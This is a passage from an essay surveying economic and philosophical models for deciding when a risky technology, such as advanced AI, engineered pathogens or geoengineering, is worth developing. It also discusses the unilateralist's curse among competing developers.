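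They recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which societies are worth having. That separation would help people apply the harm condition, because researchers with different values could estimate the chance that a technology kills a given share of humanity. The benefit condition has no equally neutral measure. The closest is probably a minimum that most moral views accept, such as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's basic needs. A lasting end to extreme poverty and most disease would meet that minimum, but settling other star systems, which supplied most of the value in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, would not.

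### Priority to suffering

Even people who agree on which experiences are good and bad can disagree about how to weigh them. On the strictest suffering-focused views, only suffering matters. On others, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, or only a much larger amount can. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight can agree that some futures are worse than extinction, but they accept more suffering in a future they call good.

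In a hypothetical interstellar civilisation, 99% of people have excellent lives and 1% live in constant misery. If each excellent life has a value of 1 and each miserable life a value of −*k*, every hundred people contribute 99 − *k*. When *k* is 1, the total is 98, close to the best possible score of 100. When *k* is 100, the total is −1, slightly worse than an empty galaxy. People who agree on what every life is like could therefore see the civilisation as a profound benefit or a severe harm, depending on the value they give *k*.

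People also draw the lines differently because they disagree about the value of creating happy people. Someone who counts each additional happy life as a gain will think a paradise that fills many galaxies is enormously better than a paradise on Earth, and that ending disease on one planet is a small improvement by comparison. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may think a paradise on Earth is already close to the best outcome, but that a world in which misery fills many galaxies would be enormously worse than today's. This person would set the threshold for profound benefit much lower and count s-risks among the most severe harms.

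The two views differ most on extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, concludes that the value of preventing extinction depends partly on how one divides one's confidence between totalism and asymmetric views. Totalism counts the happiness of all possible future people, while asymmetric views hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not correspondingly good. On an asymmetric view, the loss of future happy people may not make extinction a severe harm, but the deaths of everyone alive still may. Someone who cares a great deal about existing people can therefore give priority to preventing both suffering and extinction.

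These differences affect the verdict on particular technologies. Interstellar spacecraft could bring profound benefit if happy lives count in full, but they could also spread cruelty, conflict or neglect far beyond Earth. Emergency foods that help survivors rebuild after a global disaster make a large future more likely, so someone who fears s-risks may be unsure about them. Even this person has reasons to favour the foods, since they might leave survivors in a more stable society with better values.

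Whether someone supports settling other stars depends on their forecasts as well as their values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would oppose it if they expected most settlements to go badly, while someone who gives suffering a little extra weight might support it if they expected misery to be rare. Both could welcome a technology that prevented the misery of the 1% without affecting the other 99%, but they might disagree about one that prevented settlement altogether, because it would also prevent 99 excellent lives for every miserable one.

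## Models that weigh catastrophe against benefit, 2014 to 2026

If a technology makes both severe harm and profound benefit more probable, someone has to decide how much extra risk the benefit is worth, even once both terms are defined. Since 2014 several researchers, most of them economists, have built models of this case. Nearly all the models use the weighing reading, but their results for the acceptable risk of extinction range from almost nothing to more than 90%. The differences come mostly from assumptions about how much people gain from becoming richer or living longer, and about how safe they would be without the technology.

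### Baum's great downside dilemma

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) defines a great downside dilemma as humanity's choice of whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked out, but could destroy civilisation if it did not. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. He expects most of his readers to refuse, but notes that someone who is broke and has an illness they can't afford to treat has less to lose and more to gain.

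He thinks humanity has faced the dilemma at least twice. The first was the nuclear test of 1945, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The second came in 1974, when astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away. An alien civilisation might respond with useful knowledge or an attack. No reply can arrive for about 50,000 years, so nobody knows whether sending the message was safe.

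One of Baum's current examples is stratospheric geoengineering, putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles fall out within five or ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already struggling with the first disaster. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could conceivably cause extinction. He cites estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 to 1% a year, which adds up to between 18% and 87% over two centuries. Global warming may last much longer than that.

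Baum's argument about geoengineering applies the harm-first reading to the survival of civilisation. He says nobody can yet give a good answer about whether to use geoengineering. But he finds it plausible that civilisation could survive the worst of ordinary warming and would collapse if geoengineering suddenly stopped. If so, he thinks people may do best to abstain, however painful the warming and however unlikely a sudden stop.

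Other technologies don't pose the dilemma because they add no significant risk of catastrophe, even if they have other drawbacks. Baum's examples are sustainable design (anything from bicycles to advanced solar power), nuclear fusion and space settlement. These belong in the bottom row of the first section's table of four cases, where all four readings permit a technology. Space settlement is a doubtful example for people who fear s-risks.

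A dilemma can also disappear when the outlook without the technology is bad enough. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine intelligent across a wide range of subjects, that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched. Without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Launching the AGI therefore makes extinction less probable, so the principle's harm condition is not met. Conversely, Baum suggests that improving that outlook by reducing poverty and greenhouse gas emissions would make people less desperate, and so less tempted by dangerous technologies.

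He leaves open the hardest question, which is how to weigh the risk of extinction against the chance of a larger population. Suppose an AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the AGI, and at 51 to 49 in favor of doubling, it would be slightly larger with it. Few people would launch the AGI on those odds, which suggests that most people don't value the future in proportion to its population.

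### When to stop playing

In *Life and Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2016) treated economic growth as a possible game of Russian roulette, in which most new ideas make people richer but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a great many people. He found that under many common assumptions about what people want, safety eventually matters more than growth, and in some cases the best rate of growth falls to zero.

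He also built a less stark model in which researchers can choose to work on life-saving technologies. In it, research shifts towards safety as people get richer, and growth slows but need not stop. Matt Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation, reports some evidence that this shift has begun. Drugs and medical devices have risen from about 2% of American patents to over 10%, and the yearly cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018. Both trends fit the model, although advances in biology could explain some of the new medical patents.

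*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones 2024) weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. He made up the risk for illustration and chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

Jones compares the two effects using the value that Americans put on their lives. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. Using AI for another year raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth the risk.

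As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their yearly consumption. Once they value it at ten times their yearly consumption, the expected loss from the 1% risk equals 10% of that consumption, which cancels the gain, and they should stop using the AI. Jones writes this rule as *v*(*c*) = *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, *g* is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, which exceeds the gain, so people should never use the AI.

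When people should stop using the AI depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a 33% total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

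The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Jones scores a year of life as *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *c* is consumption, death scores 0 and *ū* is a constant chosen to match the value of life today. With γ at 2, the score is 7 − 1/*c*. If present consumption is 1, a year of life now scores 6. Doubling everyone's consumption raises the score to 6.5, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. It therefore makes little sense to accept a large risk of death, which would lose all 6 points, for a gain of at most 1.

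### Why longer life changes the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

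| | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes γ is above 1. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but a longer life justifies a much bigger one, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

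Jones discounts future years at 1% a year, and a 1% death rate brings the total discount to 2%, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 50 years of it (1/0.02). Halving the death rate lowers the total discount to 1.5% and raises that value to about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone justifies up to a 25% risk of extinction. Growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points of acceptable risk when γ is 2 or 3.

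Each of these limits gives a value for *r*, the ratio of how bad severe harm is to how good profound benefit is. If *p* is the highest risk worth taking, *r* is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For 10% growth, *r* is about 2 when γ is close to 1, and about 19 when γ is 2. Adding longer life lowers the second figure to about 2.4. Technology A from the invented example was worth having when *r* was below 8. With γ at 2, it would therefore not be worth having if its only benefit were wealth, but it would be if it also doubled life expectancy.

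In this model, caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious, depending on whether they live longer. Jones lowers the discount rate until future years count almost fully. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because people would lose more through extinction. But if people live twice as long, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a very long future of longer lives is worth much more.

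The 91.2% figure is hard to take as advice. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and most of the gain comes from people who don't exist yet. Jones replies with an example that fixes the number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan still doubles the population in the long run, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that. But this example also counts a larger population as a gain in itself, which many people would reject.

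He admits that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would set lower limits on acceptable risk. The models also leave out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. The option to wait matters a great deal when the benefit is longer life. If a safer technology could deliver the same medicine 30 years later, refusing the risk would delay the medicine by 30 years rather than lose it forever.

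The either-condition reading rules out the AI in every case in Jones's table. So does the harm-first reading, unless ordinary deaths count as part of the severe harm to be prevented. The both-conditions reading never rules it out, even at a risk of 99%. Jones also points out that people who agree on the weighing reading can disagree about the gamble because their circumstances differ. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason than rich people to accept the risk. A single decision for everyone would override one group or the other.

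### Whose forecasts to believe

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used forecasts rather than illustrative risks like Baum's and Jones's to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because science raises incomes and improves health for a long time. But faster science may also bring forward the date when terrorists can design viruses deadlier than any in nature.

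Clancy calls the period after that date the "time of perils". Slowing science would postpone both its benefits and the start of this period. The delay could prevent some attacks if AI or something else produced good defences in the meantime. He also considers the worst case, in which the time of perils starts immediately unless science pauses immediately.

His forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 170 participants. Half were specialists in the risks, and half were "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier contests at predicting near-term events. They debated over several rounds, typically spent dozens of hours on the task, and revised their answers as they went. The table gives each group's median probability that a pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by a given date.

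| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen, specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Other pathogen, specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both groups expect the danger from engineered pathogens to grow. The superforecasters' figures, spread evenly over the years, give an annual risk of about 0.03% before 2030 and 0.06% between 2030 and 2050. The specialists' figures start higher and also roughly double.

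Clancy finds that faster science is worth the risk on either group's forecasts if engineered pandemics could kill many people but not end civilisation. The new dangers would have to kill about 0.15% of the world's people every year to cancel the benefits, or around 12 million people at today's population. That is roughly ten times the number killed in traffic each year and far more than even the specialists expect.

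The answer is much less certain once extinction is possible. Clancy estimates that the yearly extinction risk forecast by the specialists is 140 times that forecast by the superforecasters. In one version of his model, someone who believes the specialists should not speed up science if they think humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. For someone who believes the superforecasters, the threshold is far higher, at around 14,000 years if it rises in proportion to the gap between the forecasts.

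Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate. They have a record of accurate predictions, but only on short-term questions. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to reward it, and the tournament's prizes for accuracy cover only the questions about 2024 and 2030. The specialists know more about biology, though people who choose to study a danger may be inclined to take it seriously. Both groups were careful, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 140, which is probably better evidence that the risk is unknown than that either estimate is right.

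This matters less on the harm-first reading, because both groups expect faster science to bring a more dangerous period sooner. Someone who follows that reading would refuse to speed up science on either forecast, unless they considered the risk estimated by the superforecasters negligible. On the weighing reading, the decision depends on the forecast and on how much the long-run future is worth.

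### How much survival is worth if the danger continues

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect a very dangerous future should value it less. If every century of human life has the same value *v*, and humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct in each one, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. (Here *r* is not the ratio of harm to benefit.) The future is worth 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century, but only four if it is 20%.

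Preventing a catastrophe this century is therefore worth less than it seems, because another will probably follow soon. In this simple model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. Even removing all of it gains only the equivalent of one century. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the initial risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth about five years of human existence. Bostrom, who assumed that humanity could last for billions of years, thought a reduction of one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years.

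Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. He lets the value of each century grow with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. With a 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. He also supposes that people could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, which gains just five-ninths of a century's value.

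The most promising way to show that reducing risk is very valuable is to assume that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. But if the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only about 0.4 of a century, because humanity probably won't survive that long. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one.

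He challenges Bostrom's view without making unusual assumptions about values. He grants its supporters' premises that future people count and that people should maximise expected value. His argument also doesn't imply that the deaths of people alive today are any less bad.

If the principle is read as weighing harm against benefit, high background risk is a reason to favour quick benefits, but not profound benefits in general. Continuing danger makes extinction less bad compared with benefits that arrive soon, such as a cure for people who are already ill. But if a technology would double the value of every future century, a shorter future reduces that gain and the loss from extinction by the same proportion, so the gamble is worth taking at any one-time risk below 50%, whether the future is worth four centuries or 999.

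### Growth as a way out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make an economic argument that the danger could be temporary and that slowing down may not be safe. They start from the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. If *X* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*). Surviving indefinitely is possible only if *X* is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero eventually.

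If the hazard rate depends on which technologies exist, faster development lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. For example, if humanity needs 50 years to get through a period with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, it has a 78% chance of surviving the period. At twice the speed, it needs 25 years and has an 88% chance. If it stopped developing technology during the period, the hazard rate would stay at 0.5% and it would have an 8% chance of lasting 500 years.

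This works even if each stage is more dangerous than the one before. The yearly risk would rise faster, but people would also reach safety sooner. If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so slowing down only postpones it.

A safe stage might also exist for a second reason. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, better technology always adds danger, but a government can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

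The model requires γ to be above 1. The same assumption makes people cautious in Jones's models, and for the same reason, but here it supports growth because the baseline is different. Jones assumes that refusing AI carries no risk of extinction, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that dangerous technologies already exist and remain dangerous until someone pays to control them.

The effect may be small. In their simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and will peak in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. That would still matter a great deal to someone who values the distant future, but a modest mistake in the assumptions could reverse it. They identify several ways this could happen:

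- Safety may improve at its own pace. If institutions or defences take a fixed number of years to develop, faster growth brings the dangers before people are ready.
- Governments may respond badly. The second mechanism assumes that they spend the right amount on safety, and Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that actual policy falls far short of this.
- People may never get tired of extra consumption. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate doesn't fall quickly enough, catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can bring it sooner.
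- The danger may come from inventing and testing technologies, not from having them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the worry about governments, concluding that even a low probability of catastrophe from advanced AI would justify large investments in safety and that current efforts are too small.

If each experiment carries the same risk whenever people perform it, doing the experiments faster changes the date of a catastrophe but not its probability. If simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, speed adds risk. Good policy can offset some of the added risk through safety measures that cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects people from every biology laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

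When existing technologies and new experiments both carry risk, an intermediate rate of growth is safest. Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period of technological development that takes 100 years at 2% growth. Existing technologies carry a risk of 0.2% a year throughout. New experiments add 0.05% a year at 2% growth, and this added risk quadruples whenever growth doubles.

| Growth rate | Years to cross | Yearly risk, existing technologies | Yearly risk, new experiments | Total chance of catastrophe |
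|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 35% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 22% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 8% | 25 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 22% |

A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), focuses on this safest speed and concludes that it is usually above zero and may easily be high. The blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that the safest speed stays above zero as long as existing technologies carry any risk.

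Below the safest speed, faster growth makes people richer and safer, so all four readings allow it. The readings differ only above that speed. In the table, the harm-first reading would cap growth at 4%, while the weighing reading might allow more risk for the sake of greater wealth. Nobody knows the safest speed, so this result is more useful as a warning against assuming that slower is safer than as a reason to go faster.

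Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also of little help in deciding whether to develop one particular technology, because they model a general acceleration in which dangerous and protective technologies all arrive sooner. Applying the principle means comparing a world that has the technology with one that lacks only that technology. A tool for designing deadlier viruses might make nobody much richer and speed up no defences, in which case their argument gives no reason to build it. They say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging such tools may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research.

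Clancy describes an earlier climate change model, by Acemoglu and colleagues (2012), in which a government makes this kind of choice. Companies focus their research on fossil fuels because fossil fuels have more customers, so renewable energy falls further behind. A carbon tax combined with research subsidies can reverse this, and the government can stop intervening once renewable energy is good enough. The intervention costs more the longer the government waits. But if nothing can replace the dangerous technology, avoiding disaster requires permanently slower growth or no growth.

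### Buying information with speed limits

Jones, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, treats the risks as known. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a technology when nobody knows whether it is good or bad. People can find out by using it more widely or by waiting while evidence accumulates. Wider use may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, and waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good.

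Trying a technology on a small scale first can be better than either launching it fully or refusing it. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of being good, which would bring a gain of 10, and a 30% chance of being bad, which would bring a loss of 30. Launching it fully has an expected value of −2, so refusing it is better. But suppose people can first try it at a tenth of the scale, with a tenth of the gain or loss, and find out which kind it is. The trial has an expected value of −0.2, and the 70% chance that the technology is good and they can then launch it fully adds 7, for a total of 6.8.

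The harm condition would forbid the full launch. Taken strictly, it would also forbid the trial, because the trial adds some risk too. The weighing reading allows the trial once the value of the information is included. Under the harm-first reading, the trial could be acceptable only if it is small enough to add negligible risk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo mainly study how a government should control a company that stands to gain more from a technology than society does, or to lose less. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the government, and the government doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. They prove that the government can get the best guaranteed result, across everything the company might know or want, with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale at each date that the government adjusts as evidence comes in.

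The government sets the cap at the speed at which it would expand the technology if it were in charge. A company that wants to go faster has to stop at the cap. If a company goes more slowly, it probably has bad news about the technology or expects to learn something by waiting. Since the company is keener on the technology than society is, its caution is also good for society, and the government has no reason to push the company forward.

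They also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the government would always want to keep. A government that announced a complicated tax might later find a better option, and a company that expected this could change its behaviour to influence the new policy. The speed limit avoids this problem because it already follows the government's best plan at every stage.

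The argument becomes stronger if people can also use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest adding a chance that a bad technology becomes a good one while people wait, for instance because researchers develop a vaccine or legislators pass better laws. They assume this is less likely once the technology is widely used. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, though the government may set it lower.

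As with Collingridge's trial and error, small trials are less useful for something like an engineered pathogen. In the example above, suppose a bad technology causes the full loss of 30 even in a trial. The trial then has an expected loss of 8.3, more than the 7 that people could gain afterwards, so they should refuse the trial. They could still learn by waiting, or from experiments that don't involve the dangerous agent. The model also assumes a single company and a government that can fully enforce its cap, so it doesn't cover a technology that rivals in other countries are free to develop faster.

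## Refusing a technology when others may build it, 1974 to 2026

Most technologies have several possible developers, often in different countries, so if one refuses to build something, another may build it anyway. The refusal may then have no effect on the probability of severe harm or profound benefit, or it may leave the technology to someone less careful.

### Comparing two gambles

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to study how a flu virus could become airborne. Her results would have a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. If nobody else would do the work, the project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives (0.05 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 5,000), so she should refuse. Most definitions of severe harm require far larger numbers, but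 the same arithmetic applies to them.

Douglas points out that in real cases someone else might produce the same results, so a scientist who refuses is exchanging one gamble for another. Suppose an equally careful rival has an 80% chance of doing the work if she refuses. Her refusal then saves 500 expected lives instead of 2,500, and it would save none if the rival were certain to go ahead. Refusing is never worse than going ahead, however likely the rival is to do the work. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a reason to think that refusal achieves little, but it gives no reason to think that building the technology does any good.

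The answer changes if a careless rival would otherwise do the project. Suppose the rival's version has a 10% chance of leading to an attack and the same chance of leading to a vaccine, and the rival will drop the project if the scientist does it first.

| | Chance of attack | Chance of vaccine | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the work | 5% | 50% | −2,500 |
| She refuses, rival has a 20% chance of going ahead | 2% | 10% | −1,500 |
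| She refuses, rival has a 40% chance | 4% | 20% | −3,000 |
| She refuses, rival has a 60% chance | 6% | 30% | −4,500 |

If the rival's chance is 20%, she should refuse on both the harm-first and the weighing readings. If it is 60%, she should do the work on either reading, because it makes the attack less probable and the vaccine more probable. Between a third and a half, her work still raises the risk of an attack, but the better odds of a vaccine outweigh that risk, so she should refuse on the harm-first reading and do the work on the weighing reading.

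All of this depends on the rival stopping. If the rival would carry on, her project adds its own risk to the rival's, and publishing her results might help the rival finish. Being first stops a competitor only in special circumstances, such as when a single patent or discovery is all there is to win.

People can also be wrong about who their rivals are. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium might cause a chain reaction. He first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States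 would use the bomb offensively.

### What one person, firm or state can change

Suppose ten laboratories could each build a harmful technology, and each correctly expects the other nine to do so. Each can say that its own refusal would not change the probability of harm, so the harm condition is not met for any laboratory taken alone. But it is met for all ten together, because the technology would not exist if they all refused. The principle therefore needs two baselines, one for a single developer refusing and one for all of them refusing. A promise to refuse as long as the others do can link individual refusal to collective refusal, because a laboratory that makes it gives up little if the rest go ahead.

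An individual scientist can seldom prevent a technology that many people could build. Under the principle, she should still avoid speeding it up unless she has good evidence that taking part makes it safer. The principle also gives her a reason to find out what others think before she releases anything. She usually has options besides publishing everything or nothing. Douglas mentions publishing only parts of the research, or publishing on condition that its distribution is restricted.

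Firms more often change what would otherwise happen. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply to Bostrom and his co-authors, that a large technology company can bring an innovation to many people at once, and that governments are unlikely to undo it if it's popular. A small company's product is easier to regulate afterwards. Large companies therefore have more reason to distrust their own first judgment.

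A firm that holds back may also slow its competitors, because production normally gets cheaper as people make more of something. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear power plants built after about 1970, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. The same effect would make a dangerous technology more expensive for everyone, including careless developers.

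States can do the most because they can change what other developers do, by banning a technology, ending its funding or negotiating a treaty. They therefore have less excuse than a scientist for treating the behaviour of others as fixed. But the same problem arises between governments. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

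### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several developers can release a technology, harmful releases become too common, even if all the developers are careful and want what is best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, each actor estimates the value of a technology and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should go ahead, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake if its error is larger than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. With *N* actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 58% for five actors and 82% for ten. The chance rises even if no actor is more reckless, because the outcome depends on the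 most optimistic estimate, just as an auction prize goes to the bidder most likely to have overvalued it.

European rabbits in Australia are one of the paper's examples. Many landowners could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

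The curse depends on how large the errors are compared with the true value. If the value is −3 and the errors are no larger than before, the chance that at least one of ten actors makes the mistake is only about 1%, because few people misjudge something so bad. If the errors are also three times as large, the chance returns to 82%. New technologies that might cause a catastrophe often fit this second case. Armstrong notes that such disasters are rare, so estimates of them rest more on models than on data, and different people reach very different answers. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers an extreme version, in which some of the people able to cause devastation would do so deliberately.

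The model's result also depends on the laboratories making independent errors. If ten laboratories rely on the same mistaken study, their errors are nearly the same, and the chance that someone goes ahead stays close to 16%. Laboratories that read the same journals probably share some of their errors, so the model's figures for ten actors are more like an upper limit than a forecast.

The curse works in reverse when any one actor can block a technology, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others think would do good. The table applies the same assumptions to five actors under three rules, for a harmful technology worth −1 and a beneficial one worth +1.

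| Rule | Harmful technology goes ahead | Beneficial technology goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can go ahead | 58% | 99.99% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Any one of the five can block | 0.01% | 42% |

A right to block a technology protects very well against harm, but it also prevents most beneficial technologies. That may be a good trade if the harm is extinction and the benefit can wait, but it would be a terrible one for an ordinary medicine.

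### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, or to block alone, until the bias disappears. One way is to require a higher estimate of the technology's value before going ahead. For four actors and technologies whose true values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, they calculate that each actor should go ahead only when the estimate is above about 1. A technology worth −1 then goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%, while one worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

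*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why a perfectly rational actor would be cautious without any special rule. Suppose a group of scientists must each decide whether to write a paper that might be dangerous. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else writes it, and if nobody else does, the others have probably judged it harmful. So she should give her own favourable impression less weight. She can't ignore it completely, though, because if everyone did that, she could learn nothing from the others' decisions not to write.

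In the post's model, the best strategy for scientists deciding alone is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each one who thinks the paper beneficial should write it with a probability of about 15%. If they all trusted their impressions, someone would write the paper 99% of the time when it was harmful. The mixed strategy reduces this to about 43%, but nobody writes a beneficial paper about 18% of the time. Talking to each other and taking a majority vote would be much better, because the vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time whether the paper was harmful or beneficial.

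People seem to correct for the curse only partly. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments whose participants included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often went ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced mistakes when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. In most other situations, participants still acted too often.

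If only those able to build a technology can vote on whether to build it, the vote leaves out people who thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the skills. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this favours enthusiasts. The vote also leaves out the millions of people whom the technology might affect.

A more basic objection is that progress has often come from people who defied the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a norm of conformity would slow progress in most fields. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour unilateral action. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies deferred so much to authority that some excess independence was useful. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so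 they may need less encouragement to act independently.

The list of heroes is also weak evidence about dangerous technologies, because nobody on it released something that could harm everyone and that nobody could take back. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could try and then abandon. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, also on the list, is famous for judging that a warning of an American missile attack was false, and so for not setting anything off.

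Armstrong notes that many institutions already correct for individual optimism. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to detect the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, namely for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is lead in petrol. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have been far more careful.

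### How often people have held back

If one optimist is enough, people might expect every useful technology to appear sooner or later. Two research projects have looked for exceptions.

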